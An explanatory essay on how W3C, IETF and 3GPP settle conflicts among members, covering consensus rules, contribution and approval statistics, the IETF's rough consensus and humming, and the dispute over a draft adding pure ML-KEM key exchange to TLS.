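# How large standards consortia turn conflicting member input into technical decisions

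## What standards consortia are and why their members disagree

A standards consortium is an organisation in which firms and other parties jointly write technical specifications. These documents set out how a product must behave so that other companies' products can work with it, such as which radio signal a phone sends, in what order two computers exchange messages, or how a browser reads a page. The idea is much older than computing. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, mention the thread size of nuts and bolts alongside the communication protocols that all Internet devices share.

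Competitors gain a good deal from a common standard. Users can exchange information across brands and combine parts from different makers, new firms can enter the market more cheaply, and each company can specialise in the component it makes best. Rivals can agree on a standard through a consortium, but they can also compete in the market to set one, follow a dominant firm, or leave their systems incompatible and connect them with converters. Market contests can delay adoption. Farrell and Simcoe cite evidence that the announcement of a rival disc format, DIVX, slowed the adoption of DVD for a time, and that a contest between two kinds of 56K modem also made buyers wait. The modem contest ended in a compromise protocol that combined elements of both designs. *Choosing How to Compete* (Besen and Farrell, 1994) describes each firm as choosing between a battle to establish a standard and ordinary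 competition within one, and points out that firms in the same industry may prefer different options.

Nobody is required to follow the standard a consortium produces. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) notes that builders can deviate from the specifications of Internet protocols, whose success rests on soft power and the pull of a large user base. Its example of a failure is OSI, a family of networking standards that formal international bodies developed in the 1980s with the backing of the European Community, IBM and others. Reconciling many interests made the OSI texts so complex that working products were hard to build. By the early 1990s, many of the committees writing them were coordinating by email that ran on the competing Internet protocols. A group that outvotes the companies it needs as implementers may end up with a specification that hardly anyone uses,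 which is one practical reason why consortia seek agreement before voting.

### Three bodies

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) write many of the specifications that phones and the Internet use. They differ in who may take part and who makes the final decisions.

| | W3C | IETF | 3GPP |
|---|---|---|---|
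| What it standardises | Technologies of the Web | Internet protocols, such as TCP/IP, HTTP and TLS | Mobile networks and the devices that connect to them |
| Who takes part | Organisations that pay for membership, plus invited experts | Any individual; there is no membership | Companies and other organisations that belong to one of seven regional partner bodies |
| Who approves the final text | The working group, W3C's staff and a review by the member organisations | The Internet Engineering Steering Group | A technical specification group |
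| Default decision rule | Consensus; a vote only to break a deadlock | Rough consensus; no votes | Consensus; failing that, the chair may call a vote, which needs 71% of votes cast |

In all three, a working group, the committee that drafts the specification, makes most of the technical decisions. A chair runs the group, and an editor (called a rapporteur in 3GPP) maintains the draft.

W3C's members are organisations. Its *Process Document* (2023) gives each of them one seat on an Advisory Committee, which reviews proposed working groups and finished specifications and elects the Advisory Board and a majority of the Technical Architecture Group. The paid staff, known as the Team, organise the work and appoint chairs. A newer version of the process took effect on 18 August 2025. It removed one late stage, so the Advisory Committee now reviews a specification while it is still a "Candidate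 Recommendation" (W3C, 2025). According to Daoust's *Process 2025* (2025), the last step now requires a working group decision, Team approval and Advisory Committee review.

The IETF has participants instead of members. Anyone can join a working group by signing up, and people formally speak for themselves, although technology companies employ some of them to contribute full-time. Governments have no reserved seats. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the IETF randomly draws ten contributors from those who meet conditions such as attending three of the last five meetings, and these ten appoint the members of the Steering Group and other senior boards.

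3GPP is a joint project of seven standards organisations, two from Japan and one each from China, Europe, India, Korea and the United States. It is not a legal entity, and a company must belong to one of the seven to take part. Under the current rules (3GPP, 2026), technical specification groups approve the texts. Each group covers a broad area such as radio access and sets up working groups beneath it. The seven partners then convert the approved texts into regional standards. Baron, Gupta and Roberts (2015), in *Unpacking 3GPP standards*, counted 279 firms on the 2014 membership list, after merging subsidiaries into their parent companies. The firms had headquarters in 37 countries, yet 82% had joined through ETSI, the European partner, so the partner a company joins through is a poor guide to where it is based.

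All three sets of rules use the word "consensus". The general definition comes from a 2004 guide by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, which is reproduced in Electropedia's entry *consensus* (2013). It defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned, after a process that tries to take every party's view into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. According to a note in the definition, consensus need not imply unanimity. 3GPP uses this definition almost word for word. W3C's wording is stricter because it requires that nobody in the group has a sustained objection, whereas the ISO and IEC wording leaves room to decide that a lone objector is not an important part of the interests concerned. W3C offsets this by allowing a chair to record a decision despite dissent.

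The IETF uses an even looser notion, rough consensus, which allows a group to go ahead over an objection that it has considered and answered. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) explains the idea by distinguishing choices that are merely unappealing from those that are truly problematic. People who can live with the chosen option are part of the consensus, even if they preferred another.

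### Wanting a standard and wanting one's own

Much of the disagreement in these groups is among members who all want a common standard but prefer different technologies. Economists model this as a small game. In the version in *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2019), each of two firms earns a private benefit *b* if it uses the technology it prefers. Each also earns a coordination benefit *c* if both use the same technology. Suppose Firm 1 prefers technology A, Firm 2 prefers technology B, *b* is 2, and *c* is 3. In each cell below, Firm 1's payoff comes first.

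| | Firm 2 uses A | Firm 2 uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 uses A** | 5, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Firm 1 uses B** | 0, 0 | 3, 5 |

If the two firms go their own ways, each gets 2. If they settle on standard A, Firm 1 gets 5 and Firm 2 gets 3, and settling on standard B reverses the figures. Both firms therefore prefer either standard to none, and neither gains by abandoning a shared standard on its own. Either standard gives the pair a total of 8, so they disagree only about who gets the 5. Distributional conflict is this kind of disagreement, which arises because different options favor different members, even when all prefer some standard to none.

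Firms can lose the gains from compatibility by disagreeing over which technology to adopt. Suppose they choose without an agreement, each unsure what the other will do. The game then has a further equilibrium in which each firm sticks to its own technology with probability (*b* + *c*)/2*c*, which here is 5/6. They end up compatible only about 28% of the time, and each earns 2.5 on average, less than the 3 that the losing firm would have earned under an agreed standard. As *b* approaches *c*, the chance of compatibility falls towards zero. When *b* is close to zero, a conversation should be enough for the firms to agree.

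The game leaves out technical quality. In a real group, one option may be better engineered, and members argue almost entirely about technical merit. Firm 2 would do better to look for a flaw in A than to object that A costs it 2 units of profit. In Resnick's terms, it has a motive to present an unappealing choice as a problematic one. Its complaint may still be correct. Farrell and Simcoe expect that, where performance is hard to measure, firms and users will grow more sceptical of what interested parties say about their own designs, so self-interest can cast doubt even on sound technical arguments.

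There is some direct evidence that such conflict matters. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2012) models committee bargaining and tests the model on IETF data. The IETF produced standards more slowly between 1993 and 2003, and the paper links the slowdown to distributional conflicts that came with the commercialisation of the Internet. The evidence covers only one body over one decade, but it fits what the game predicts when *b* rises.

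The table does not cover some disputes. Simcoe and Watson allow *c* to be negative for one firm, typically an established company whose customers could leave more easily if rival products worked with its own. That company wants no standard at all, so a compromise on the technology will not satisfy it. From outside, this can look the same as wanting a different standard. Simcoe and Watson suggest that the sign of a firm that wants no standard is that it changes its preferred technology every time its rival tries to become compatible with it.

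### Where the private benefit comes from

Members often disagree because of products they have already sold. Firms favor standards that preserve their investment in existing designs. A company with many customers tends to like designs that make switching costly, while newcomers prefer designs that make it easy. A head start in developing a technology causes similar disagreement. Simcoe and Watson recount a case study of Wi-Fi in which competing chip makers shipped "pre-standard" products while pressing the committee towards the technology they were already marketing.

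Patents give members more to gain or lose, since a firm whose patented method becomes part of a standard can charge everyone who implements it. Several mobile communications firms have made significant profits from such licences. W3C's patent policy commits participants in a working group to royalty-free licences for implementations. Under 3GPP's rules, the partner bodies should encourage licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, which still permit a fee. Patents therefore probably matter less in disputes at W3C, though products already sold and head starts matter there too.

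Change also costs money, and those who benefit seldom pay for it. Bucknall and colleagues trace the adoption of secure Internet protocols and show how long this can delay the use of a finished standard. The IETF standardised IPv6, the successor to the Internet's original addressing scheme, in 1998. Only around half of Internet users use it today, partly because it does not work with its predecessor and early adopters bore the expense. The IETF published the specification for HTTPS, which encrypts web traffic, in 2000, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still used the unencrypted version by default. Members who foresee such costs have good reason to raise them while the standard is still being drafted.

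Regulation divides members because they sell in countries with different rules. 3GPP avoids this dispute by requiring its specifications to include any option that a region or nation mandates by regulation, and its technical groups "should not debate" whether the option belongs there. The specifications therefore contain more options, and the added burden presumably falls mostly on firms that sell in several regions.

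### Three ways to prevail

To ask whose views prevail in a consortium is to ask one of three questions, and each needs its own evidence.

A member may prevail by having its proposal accepted. To study this, a researcher needs a list of the written proposals, called contributions, that members submit to a working group, with the author and decision for each. Much of the research concerns 3GPP because it publishes such lists.

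A member may also succeed by having its text stay in a specification, but accepted text can later be replaced because specifications keep changing for years. Baron and colleagues found 1,231 3GPP specifications with at least one formal change request, and these averaged 124 requests each. One specification, on setting up multimedia calls, had 2,362. Finding out whose wording survived requires comparing successive versions and tracing each passage to whoever proposed it.

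Finally, a member may prevail by getting an unwanted option removed or delayed. Farrell and Simcoe report the case of Ember, a networking start-up that allegedly joined several standards organisations to keep new standards away from its core technology. A firm can do this without submitting any proposals, so a list of accepted contributions would not show its influence. Evidence of it can be found in minutes, recorded objections, votes and the time a text spends at each stage. Some of this influence leaves no written record, since members may not propose what they expect a powerful rival to block.

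Acceptance is the easiest of the three to count, and people are tempted to read the figures as a measure of power. Baron and colleagues, two of whom worked at Qualcomm, a company with large interests in mobile standards, collected 301,316 contributions to 3GPP working groups from 2005 to 2013. The groups approved 27% of them. This does not quite support the paper's conclusion that less than a third of proposals enter the standard, because the contributions also include agendas, minutes and letters between committees. Another 24% went back for revision, so one idea can be counted first as a failure and later as a success. A further 15% received no treatment, usually for lack of time.

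Of the 152,854 requests on record to change an existing specification, the technical specification groups agreed to 52% and rejected 2%, an approval rate of about 96% among those they either agreed to or rejected. This rate doesn't show that members usually get their way, because the database covers only requests that had reached the upper level, after the working groups had done most of the arguing. Also, 58% of the requests were essential corrections, which repair errors, ambiguities or mismatches between documents, while only 16% added a feature. Few members have a reason to oppose the repair of an error. A company that submits a hundred such repairs and sees them all pass has a perfect acceptance rate, but it may have less influence over the design than a company that proposed five features, met resistance on all of them, and got two accepted.

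## How a proposal gets before the group, and who submits most of them

A firm with a new idea first has to get the subject taken up, and the consortia handle this differently. 3GPP asks for named supporters, the IETF leaves adoption to its working groups, and the W3C requires a charter that covers the topic. Approval rates cover only proposals that reached a group, so ideas that fail at this point aren't counted as rejections.

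### From work item to change request in 3GPP

In 3GPP, new work begins with a work item, a document that defines a task's scope, its schedule and the specifications it will produce or change. Under the current rules, the document must name at least four supporting members, and 3GPP expects them to keep contributing until drafting ends. The technical specification group approves the item and enters it in the work programme with a "new" flag. Any member may object while the item has this flag, which an item entered in March, for example, keeps until the end of April. The Project Co-ordination Group, which sits above the technical specification groups, adopts the item unless it receives a "substantial objection".

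The flag comes off on schedule even if someone has objected. The objector must then raise the matter with the chair of the technical specification group and, if that fails, with the Project Co-ordination Group. Supporters also have to keep a project moving, because the technical specification group considers closing any item that makes no progress for about six months.

A well-connected firm can easily find four supporters. Baron and colleagues collected 3,060 work items, and those that listed supporters had 9.6 supporting companies on average. Ten companies supplied 58% of all the supporting signatures, and one company had signed 1,815 items. The rule also counts memberships, and a large company can hold several through its subsidiaries. 3GPP keeps a register of corporate groups but uses it only to limit their votes, so in principle one company's subsidiaries could supply all four names.

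Once the item is approved, members send in contributions. ETSI's *Technical Specification Group working methods* (2022), the European edition of a 3GPP manual, lists 22 types, from agendas to complete drafts. While a specification is still a draft, a member proposes wording through a "pseudo-change request". When the text is stable, the technical specification group takes control of it, and every later change needs a formal change request with the exact new wording. Baron and colleagues say this handover happens when about 80% of the development work is done. After it, a firm can no longer change the text by persuading the working group alone. It must then also persuade the technical specification group, and both groups have already accepted the existing text, which favors firms that contribute early.

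At the meeting the author presents the contribution, and any delegate may object. The author then usually reworks the text with the objector and brings back a revision, sometimes several times. A working group records a favourable decision as "agreed" if a higher body must confirm it and "approved" if its own decision is final. The manual now recommends "not pursued" instead of "rejected", which has "emotive implications", so anyone counting refusals in recent records has to search for both terms.

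Working groups can also decide by email between meetings. Each group may write its own procedure if it documents the rules and delegates can tell when they may have missed a relevant message. In the manual's example, members have two weeks to comment, and if nobody does, "agreement is granted automatically". School of Specs' *3GPP 21.900 v20.0.0* reproduces a later version of the manual with the same sentence. Treating silence as agreement saves meeting time on routine corrections, but a firm whose one delegate covers several groups can end up agreeing to text that the delegate never opened.

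Attending meetings also costs money. Working groups met six to eight times a year, on different continents, in the period Baron and colleagues studied. Under the current rules, only delegates in the room at a face-to-face meeting may object or vote, even when others follow online. 3GPP urges a member that cannot send anyone to find another member to present its views. As a last resort, the member may ask the chair to introduce its documents, but the chair may decline.

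### Adoption in the IETF, charters in the W3C

Anyone can submit a proposal to the IETF as an Internet-Draft. It starts as an individual draft, which represents only its author's views. If a working group adopts it, the group takes control of the text, and the author needs the group's agreement to change it. The IETF sets no minimum number of supporters, so an author's main problem is getting enough people to read the draft and care about it. *What's in a (Missing) Name?* (Simcoe and Waguespack, 2009) describes working-group drafts as essentially commissioned by the group and much more likely to be published than ordinary submissions.

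At the W3C, much of this argument happens before the working group exists. Many ideas start in community groups, which anyone can join, but only a working group can produce a W3C standard. Each working group needs a charter that sets its scope and lists what it will write, and the member organisations review the charter before work starts. A company that keeps a topic out of the charter does not have to oppose the proposal later in the group.

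Until recently the stage before that review was informal. The August 2025 process turned it into a Charter Refinement phase, with a record of the issues raised and the decisions on them. W3C wants the phase to reduce the number of formal objections at the members' review by settling small problems earlier and working towards consensus on larger ones. It also wants charter drafters to address comments they might otherwise have ignored. According to PPC Land's trade press article *W3C streamlines web standards process with major document updates*, the staff choose a Chartering Facilitator, who is responsible for bringing people to agreement on the draft.

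A member's representative can formally ask the staff to start the refinement phase. The drafters of the new process had trouble deciding what should happen if the staff refuse. According to minutes that W3C (2025) published from a February meeting, a single formal objection to the refusal would set off a Council, the W3C's procedure for ruling on objections, which one participant called expensive. The alternative under discussion was to start refinement automatically once five members had objected. That threshold was meant to stop one person from derailing the staff while still letting a group that insisted get its way.

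Few members took part in approving these rules. Jia (2025), who announced the result for the W3C, reported 23 votes in support, in a consortium of well over 300 members. An earlier chance to comment on charters will mostly help organisations that already have someone following them.

### Who writes the contributions in 3GPP

Most organisations that attend 3GPP meetings submit few or no contributions. Baron and colleagues found 492 firms that had attended at least one meeting. Nine of them, about 2%, submitted 60% of all contributions, and 161 submitted none. The yearly total rose from 13,991 in 2005 to 50,519 in 2009, when the first 4G specifications came out. The number of contributing firms rose only from 129 to 173, so the average per contributing firm rose from about 108 documents a year to 292.

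The concentration differs between working groups, as a selection shows:

| Working group | Subject | Firms attending | Share of them that submitted anything | Share of contributions from the ten most active firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA1 | What services the system should offer | 185 | 71% | 47% |
| SA2 | Overall architecture | 205 | 56% | 65% |
| RAN1 | Physical radio link | 205 | 51% | 64% |
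| RAN2 | Protocols that run over the radio link | 191 | 54% | 70% |
| CT4 | Protocols inside the core network | 116 | 67% | 79% |

SA1 writes the requirements, SA2 turns them into an architecture, and other groups then fill in the technical detail. Input is least concentrated at the requirements stage, where more firms contribute than at the later stages. A likely reason is that a network operator can describe a service it wants without paying for the laboratory work that a new radio technique requires.

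Attendance looks more even than submissions, but the evidence is thinner. More than 200 firms attended RAN1 at least once between 2005 and 2014, and delegates to all groups spent about 3.45 million hours in meetings, counting eight hours per day. Baron and colleagues break these hours down by working group but not by firm, so their figures show that 55% of the time went into the radio groups, but not whether the nine firms that submitted the most also accounted for most of the attendance.

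A firm that submits nothing may still have influence, because it can object to what others submit. Gupta (2013), in *The process and data behind standard setting in wireless communications*, makes this argument about the silent majority, many of whom are manufacturers that attend to follow a technology they will have to build. They have the same right to object as the firms that submit, but using it takes time. Baron and colleagues collected contributions from some 600 meetings, roughly 500 from each. If a group went through all of one meeting's contributions in one room over five eight-hour days, each would get less than five minutes. Many need no debate, but a delegate has to find a contribution before objecting to it.

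### Do the heavy contributors succeed more often?

Baron and colleagues do not break approvals down by type of firm. Gupta, one of the dataset's two Qualcomm authors, had made a rough comparison in the 2013 draft, which is labelled preliminary and incomplete. The draft covers 183,955 contributions to the radio groups between 2005 and 2012, of which the groups approved 31%. Gupta found that in RAN1 and RAN2, the ten organisations that submitted most had approval rates similar to those of all the others combined. The draft presents this as evidence against the worry that big participants control the process.

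The result suggests that the groups did not simply approve whatever the largest firms sent. It is much weaker evidence about influence, because firms with equal approval rates can have very different numbers of contributions approved. In RAN2, ten firms sent 70% of the contributions and 94 others sent the rest. If RAN2 approved the same share from both sets of firms, each of the ten would on average have had about 22 times as many contributions approved as each of the others.

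The comparison also hides differences among "all the others". A few middle-sized contributors probably wrote most of that category's documents, so firms that submitted only two or three could have done far worse with little effect on the average. There are no separate figures for operators and equipment makers, or for large and small companies. Firms also choose what to submit, so a small company that sends only its safest proposals might match the approval rate of a large company that also submits riskier ones.

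The number of organisations that sign a proposal may matter more than the size of the firm behind it. In Gupta's data, contributions gained signatories as they were revised, and those with more signatories were more likely to be approved. Signing up a rival may win a proposal votes, or rivals may simply sign proposals that were going to pass anyway. Either way, a small firm's success may owe something to a large co-author, and a table of approvals by firm would credit both. Firms may also have found their co-authors through alliances outside the committee.

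Qualcomm had a stake in the question Gupta studied, although the draft presents its views as Gupta's own. The research centre at Northwestern University where Baron worked has also received money from Qualcomm and Intel, according to the acknowledgements in Baron and Kanevskaia's *Competition for SDO leadership positions*. These ties are no reason to doubt the counts, which anyone can check against 3GPP's public files, but the claim that equal approval rates prove equal treatment deserves more caution.

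### Who has people in the W3C's groups

Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz (2025), in *Who shapes Web standards?*, counted people instead of documents. They took the July 2024 membership lists of all 195 temporary W3C groups, linked each participant to an employer or other organisation, and treated an organisation's number of representatives as a sign of its interests. The 195 included chartered groups, such as working groups, which are restricted to members, staff and invited experts, and community and business groups, which are open to anyone.

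In the chartered groups, 20 of 397 organisations supplied half of all representatives. Representation was more concentrated there than in the open groups, with Gini indices of 0.68 and 0.44, where 0 means every organisation has the same number and values near 1 mean a few have nearly all. Xavier and colleagues suspect that the membership fee selects for large organisations and those keenest to influence standards. Across all groups, Google had 693 representatives, about three times as many as Microsoft in second place. Apart from the invited experts, the four largest delegations came from browser makers.

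Companies with more than 250 employees supplied 69% of the members' representatives. Organisations with headquarters in the United States supplied 66%, and those based in China, the next largest group, supplied 8%. These shares cover both open and chartered groups, not the working groups alone. A language model classified company size from the organisations' websites, and it was right in 87% of the 60 cases that the researchers checked by hand. Errors at that rate could shift the 69% by some points, especially if an organisation with a large delegation was misclassified, but they are unlikely to remove the majority.

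Organisations in the W3C also tend to specialise, which these totals do not show. Among the 266 organisations with people in the 38 largest groups, 91% put more than half of their representatives into one of five broad topics, such as payments or accessibility. A small organisation working on maps for the Web may rarely meet Google's delegation. Xavier and colleagues conclude that specialised groups leave room for other interests, though they measured only who was present in these groups, not what anyone achieved there. The largest firms put most of their people into core browser technology, advertising and privacy, where decisions affect nearly every Web user.

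A head count gives equal weight to an engineer who writes half a specification and a colleague who joined the mailing list to stay informed. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge this and mention authorship, editing and chairing as other routes to influence. Having more people may help a company defend a position in several groups at once or make its support look broader. The data come from a single moment, so they also cannot show whether an organisation's views gained support after it sent more people.

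### What happened when the IETF hid the authors' names

Counts of documents and people don't show why some proposals get further. Well-known authors may write better drafts, or readers may give their drafts more time. These explanations are hard to separate because the people with the best reputations have often done the best work. Simcoe and Waguespack found a case where the IETF had accidentally separated them.

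The IETF announced every new draft to its participants in a short email. Between 2000 and 2003, about 80 new or revised drafts arrived each week, averaging 23 pages, and submissions piled up before meetings. When the staff were overloaded, they often replaced the list of authors in the announcement with "et al.", regardless of who the authors were. A draft by a well-known author could therefore be announced with or without that author's name.

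Simcoe and Waguespack treated chairing an IETF working group as a marker of high status. They compared how much the chance of publication fell when the email hid a chair's name with how much it fell when it hid an ordinary author's. Drafts sent in a rush before a meeting might be worse than others, but if the rush affected both groups equally, it would lower their chances by a similar amount. Any extra loss for the chairs could then be attributed to the missing name.

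Hiding the names hurt chairs more than other authors. In the 2009 draft of the study, names explained up to two-thirds of the gap in publication rates between high-status and other authors, and in the published version, *Status, Quality, and Attention*, up to three-quarters. If chairs published 20% of their drafts and everyone else 8%, for example, hiding the names would cut the gap by two-thirds, from 12 percentage points to 4. These percentages are invented, and the real chance of publication was small. The effect is surprisingly large for such a small change, since anyone could still find the names on the first page of the draft.

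A chair's name seems to have helped a draft by drawing attention to it. When the announcement showed a chair's name, the draft attracted more discussion on the mailing lists and went through more revisions. Comments help an author find faults and build support, so a draft that readers notice early may improve more. The advantage of a known name would then grow during the process, even if every later reader judged the text on its merits.

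Hiding the names made no difference for drafts that a working group had already adopted, which had readers anyway. Names seem to matter most before adoption, when an author is competing for the time of people who have no obligation to read the draft. The finding is specific to the IETF, where people take part as individuals. In 3GPP, contributions carry company names, and the records contain no similar accident that would show whether delegates read some companies' documents first.

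Readers may also have recognised an author's employer from the name, or remembered a good earlier draft, and the experiment cannot separate these effects from the effect of status. Simcoe and Waguespack therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit on the effect of status. They measured whether a draft was published, which does not show whose technical choices survived in the final text.

Simcoe and Waguespack also asked whether the readers' habit was reasonable. If chairs were getting weak drafts through on their names, their published documents should have been worse than other people's. They found no sign of this in citations. Other IETF documents cited the chairs' work more often, while patents and academic articles cited both groups about equally. They tentatively conclude that a familiar name was a useful guide to quality. But only published drafts have citations, so the test misses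 good proposals by unknown authors that nobody took the time to read.

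## Rough consensus in the IETF

A draft in the IETF has to get past its readers' objections, which the organisation does not settle by vote. David Clark, one of the Internet's early engineers, told the IETF's 1992 plenary meeting that it believed in "rough consensus and running code" and rejected voting, kings and presidents. Two documents in the RFC series, where the IETF publishes its standards and procedures, explain how working groups apply rough consensus. RFC 2418, from 1998, contains the rules for working groups, and RFC 7282 is Resnick's guide to the principles behind them.

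### From an objection to a decision

Suppose a group must choose between two data formats. The chair asks whether everyone is happy with format A, and several people raise technical objections. The chair then asks about format B and hears even more. Resnick thinks the chair should resolve this apparent deadlock by asking instead whether anyone cannot live with format A, because almost any engineering choice disappoints someone. People who merely prefer B then have little reason to speak, and the chair can ask those who do speak what exactly is wrong with A.

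The group examines the reason for each objection. It may decide that the objector is right and change the text, or it may convince the objector that the problem is solvable or only a matter of taste. In both cases the group has reached full consensus.

Consensus is rough when an objector remains unpersuaded. In Resnick's example, someone complains that protocol X is clumsy and that protocol Y would be cleaner and easier to program. The others agree that Y is more elegant, but they have a lot of working code that resembles X and do not want to risk an untested design. If the group has seriously considered the complaint and the vast majority think the trade-off is worthwhile, the chair may declare rough consensus for X.

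Before declaring rough consensus despite an objection, the chair has to judge whether the group understood what it would lose by not making the change the objector wants, and whether the result still meets the technical requirements of the work. The chair also has to give the objector a reasoned explanation that doesn't rely on how many people called the objection invalid, because that would amount to a vote. An objector who still thinks the point is essential can appeal, and a technical error is always valid grounds.

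A proposal also needs some support. Resnick would not call it consensus if nobody objects because nobody cares. A chair therefore has to look for active support as well as objections. This matters most when a group is deciding whether to take up new work.

### Agreements that do not count

A minority may still think a proposal is seriously flawed but lack the energy to keep arguing, and tell the others to do what they want. Resnick calls this capitulation. A chair who mistakes it for consent leaves a technical fault in the standard, so the group must answer the objection even if the person who raised it no longer wants to discuss it. The same applies when an outsider points out a serious problem and never returns. In 3GPP's example procedure for email approval, by contrast, members who stay silent count as having agreed.

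Resnick considers horse-trading even worse. Two participants who object to each other's proposals both withdraw their objections so that both proposals can go in, which leaves the standard with two unresolved problems instead of one.

Horse-trading seems more sensible when members disagree only about who profits. Two firms that expect to meet again could each win one standard and lose another, and the trade would leave no technical fault unanswered, although it could still burden implementers with an extra option. Resnick's argument applies when the withdrawn objections were technically sound. Since members present nearly all their objections as technical, a chair who sees two withdrawn on the same day cannot easily tell which kind they were. Banning such trades is safer for the quality of the standard, but it removes one way of settling conflicts over profit.

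### Why the IETF hums

The IETF says it cannot vote because it has no members. Groups often recruit outside experts mid-project, so it would be unclear who could vote. The IETF also makes final decisions on its mailing lists, where participants who missed a meeting can still raise problems.

At a meeting, a chair who wants a sense of the room may ask people to hum for one option and then for the other. Hums are fairly anonymous and hard to count, which discourages people from thinking that the number of supporters settles the matter. If option A gets a much stronger hum than option B, the chair can begin by asking what is wrong with A, because the group will probably reach agreement sooner that way. A few loud hums for A and many lukewarm ones for B may suggest that some people see a serious problem with B. If the hums are evenly split, the chair can start with either option, and some groups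 have tossed a coin to choose. The option discussed first can still be rejected if someone finds a fatal flaw in it.

Resnick wrote the guide partly because chairs were already misusing the hum. Some put every question to the room and declared consensus for the louder side. Someone with an important concern may also not raise it after hearing a roomful of people hum in support of the proposal. Asking first who supports going forward may produce more support than asking the same question after some critical ones. A chair who already senses agreement should therefore skip the hum, say that there seems to be agreement, and ask whether anybody has concerns.

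### Weighing issues instead of counting heads

The IETF's earlier working-group rules, published in 1994 as RFC 1603, stated that "the dominant view of the working group shall prevail". Groups could establish that view by ballot, by humming or by any other method they agreed on, although shouting and persistence were not supposed to count. RFC 2418 added that 51% of a group was too little for rough consensus and that 99% was better than rough, and it left the chair to judge anything in between.

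Resnick objects to judging consensus by percentages. Counting may give a good guess at the result, but a valid objection from a few people can get lost.

An IETF working group may reject an objection but may not ignore it, however many people support the draft. If a hundred people say that a protocol is ready, five reply that it will overload networks because it cannot slow down when they are congested, and nobody answers the five, the group does not have rough consensus.

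In the other case, a group has about half a dozen active experts. All but one want to keep a well-understood algorithm, and the other prefers a more elegant one that works especially well on their own hardware. The majority answer that the existing algorithm is good enough everywhere and that a new one carries more risk, and the chair finds rough consensus. The objector then gets a hundred people, mostly colleagues who have never taken part, to write in support of the new algorithm. The chair asks each of them for information the group has not considered, and none replies. The chair may still declare rough consensus for the old algorithm, with about five people for it and a hundred against. Resnick admits that this may be the hardest call a chair can face, and that an appeals body would find it incredibly difficult to sort out.

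The second case shows how rough consensus protects a group from vote stuffing, the recruitment of supporters who have nothing to add. Both examples are easier to judge than real disputes, though, because Resnick tells the reader that the congestion problem is real and that the hundred recruits know nothing about algorithms. A chair usually faces informed people on both sides who disagree about whether someone has answered an objection.

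RFC 7282 is only an "Informational" document. It records the community's agreement on principles, does not change any process, and acknowledges that many practices at the time did not follow those principles. A chair who decides by counting heads goes against the IETF's stated principles, but an objector may have trouble showing that the chair has broken a rule.

### A disputed draft on encryption

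A recent test came in the working group on TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. When two computers open a TLS connection, they first agree on a secret key. The methods long used for this rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, so someone who records encrypted traffic today might be able to read it years from now. ML-KEM, which the US standards agency NIST standardised in August 2024, is a newer method designed to withstand quantum computers. Many engineers want to combine it with an older, classical method in a "hybrid", so that a recorded session stays secret if either method remains secure. The group developed such hybrids separately, and the IETF published them in August 2026 as the standards-track document *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3* (Kwiatkowski and Stebila, 2026).

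The dispute concerned a draft by Deirdre Connolly that defines "pure" ML-KEM, without a classical component. Connolly was one of the group's three chairs and, as the author, stepped aside from judging consensus. On 1 April 2025 the other two, Sean Turner and Joseph Salowey, asked the group whether to adopt the draft. Two weeks later they declared consensus to adopt it, and the cryptographer D. J. Bernstein protested the same day.

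In a review published on an IETF mailing list (2025), Paul Wouters, the Area Director responsible for the group, counted 23 of the 30 participants in favour, six against and one ambivalent. Area Directors are the members of the Steering Group who supervise working groups in a particular field. The 23 included Connolly, the author, who had stepped aside as a chair.

Supporters wanted the draft mainly for customers who rely on NIST's standards and certification, including governments outside the United States. Some also argued that one method is simpler than two. Opponents replied that a failsafe is better than none, that adding the classical method adds almost no overhead, and that outsiders would take publication as a sign of approval.

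When Bernstein challenged the decision, Turner gave the chairs' reason as "clearly sufficient interest to work on this draft". That sounds like a test of support, whereas the test in RFC 7282 is whether the group has answered the objections. Support is a more natural test for adopting a draft than for publishing one, since the group can still change the text after adoption, and Resnick accepts that a chair may want to know whether new work has enough backing. But the chairs' reason does not explain why the six opponents' argument failed.

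Wouters gave them a fuller answer seven months later. He argued that ML-KEM had no known flaw and that the IETF was not phasing out classical methods used alone, so it would be odd to insist on a hybrid for ML-KEM. If quantum computers became powerful enough, the hybrid's classical component would be worth little anyway. He added that the draft was already marked "not recommended" and that adopting it would give the group control over its warnings. He concluded that the case against publication rested more on personal views of risk and trust than on agreed facts.

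Marin Ivezic, who runs a quantum security consultancy, points out in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026) that none of the objectors claims ML-KEM is broken. They fear that someone may break it later and read every pure ML-KEM session recorded in the meantime, so the absence of a known flaw is a weak reply to them. In Resnick's terms, Wouters treated the pure option as unappealing to some people, while its opponents regarded it as truly problematic. Wouters also argued in an earlier reply on the IETF list (2025) that people who prefer hybrids are free to use them. That is a better answer for companies that configure their own servers than for website visitors, who rarely know which method protects their connection.

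### Bernstein's appeals

An objector in the IETF first takes a complaint to the chairs, then to the responsible Area Director, then to the Steering Group (IESG) and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which oversees the standards process. Bernstein escalated his complaint through these levels. In *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (2025), he argued that the chairs had made mistakes in both their procedure and their conclusion.

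Most of the early argument was about the form of the complaint. Bernstein sent it to the Area Directors in June 2025 as a link to a PDF, which said he did not consent to the IETF posting modified versions of his complaints. Wouters refused to process it, partly because of that statement and partly because Bernstein's email account filtered incoming messages and could ask senders to pay $250. On 1 October 2025, the IESG ruled that the email filter did not justify the refusal but the statement about rights did. It denied the appeal and gave Bernstein 14 days to refile the complaint with the Area Directors.

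Bernstein went back to the Steering Group instead. This time it ignored the disputed statement and, in its second answer (2025), asked the responsible Area Director, Wouters, to decide whether the chairs had been right to call rough consensus, which nobody had yet reviewed. The Steering Group had acknowledged in its first answer that Wouters could have disregarded the statement in June. If he had, or if Bernstein had removed it, the chairs' decision could have been reviewed on its merits several months earlier. By the time the review appeared in November, the group was already deciding whether to publish the draft.

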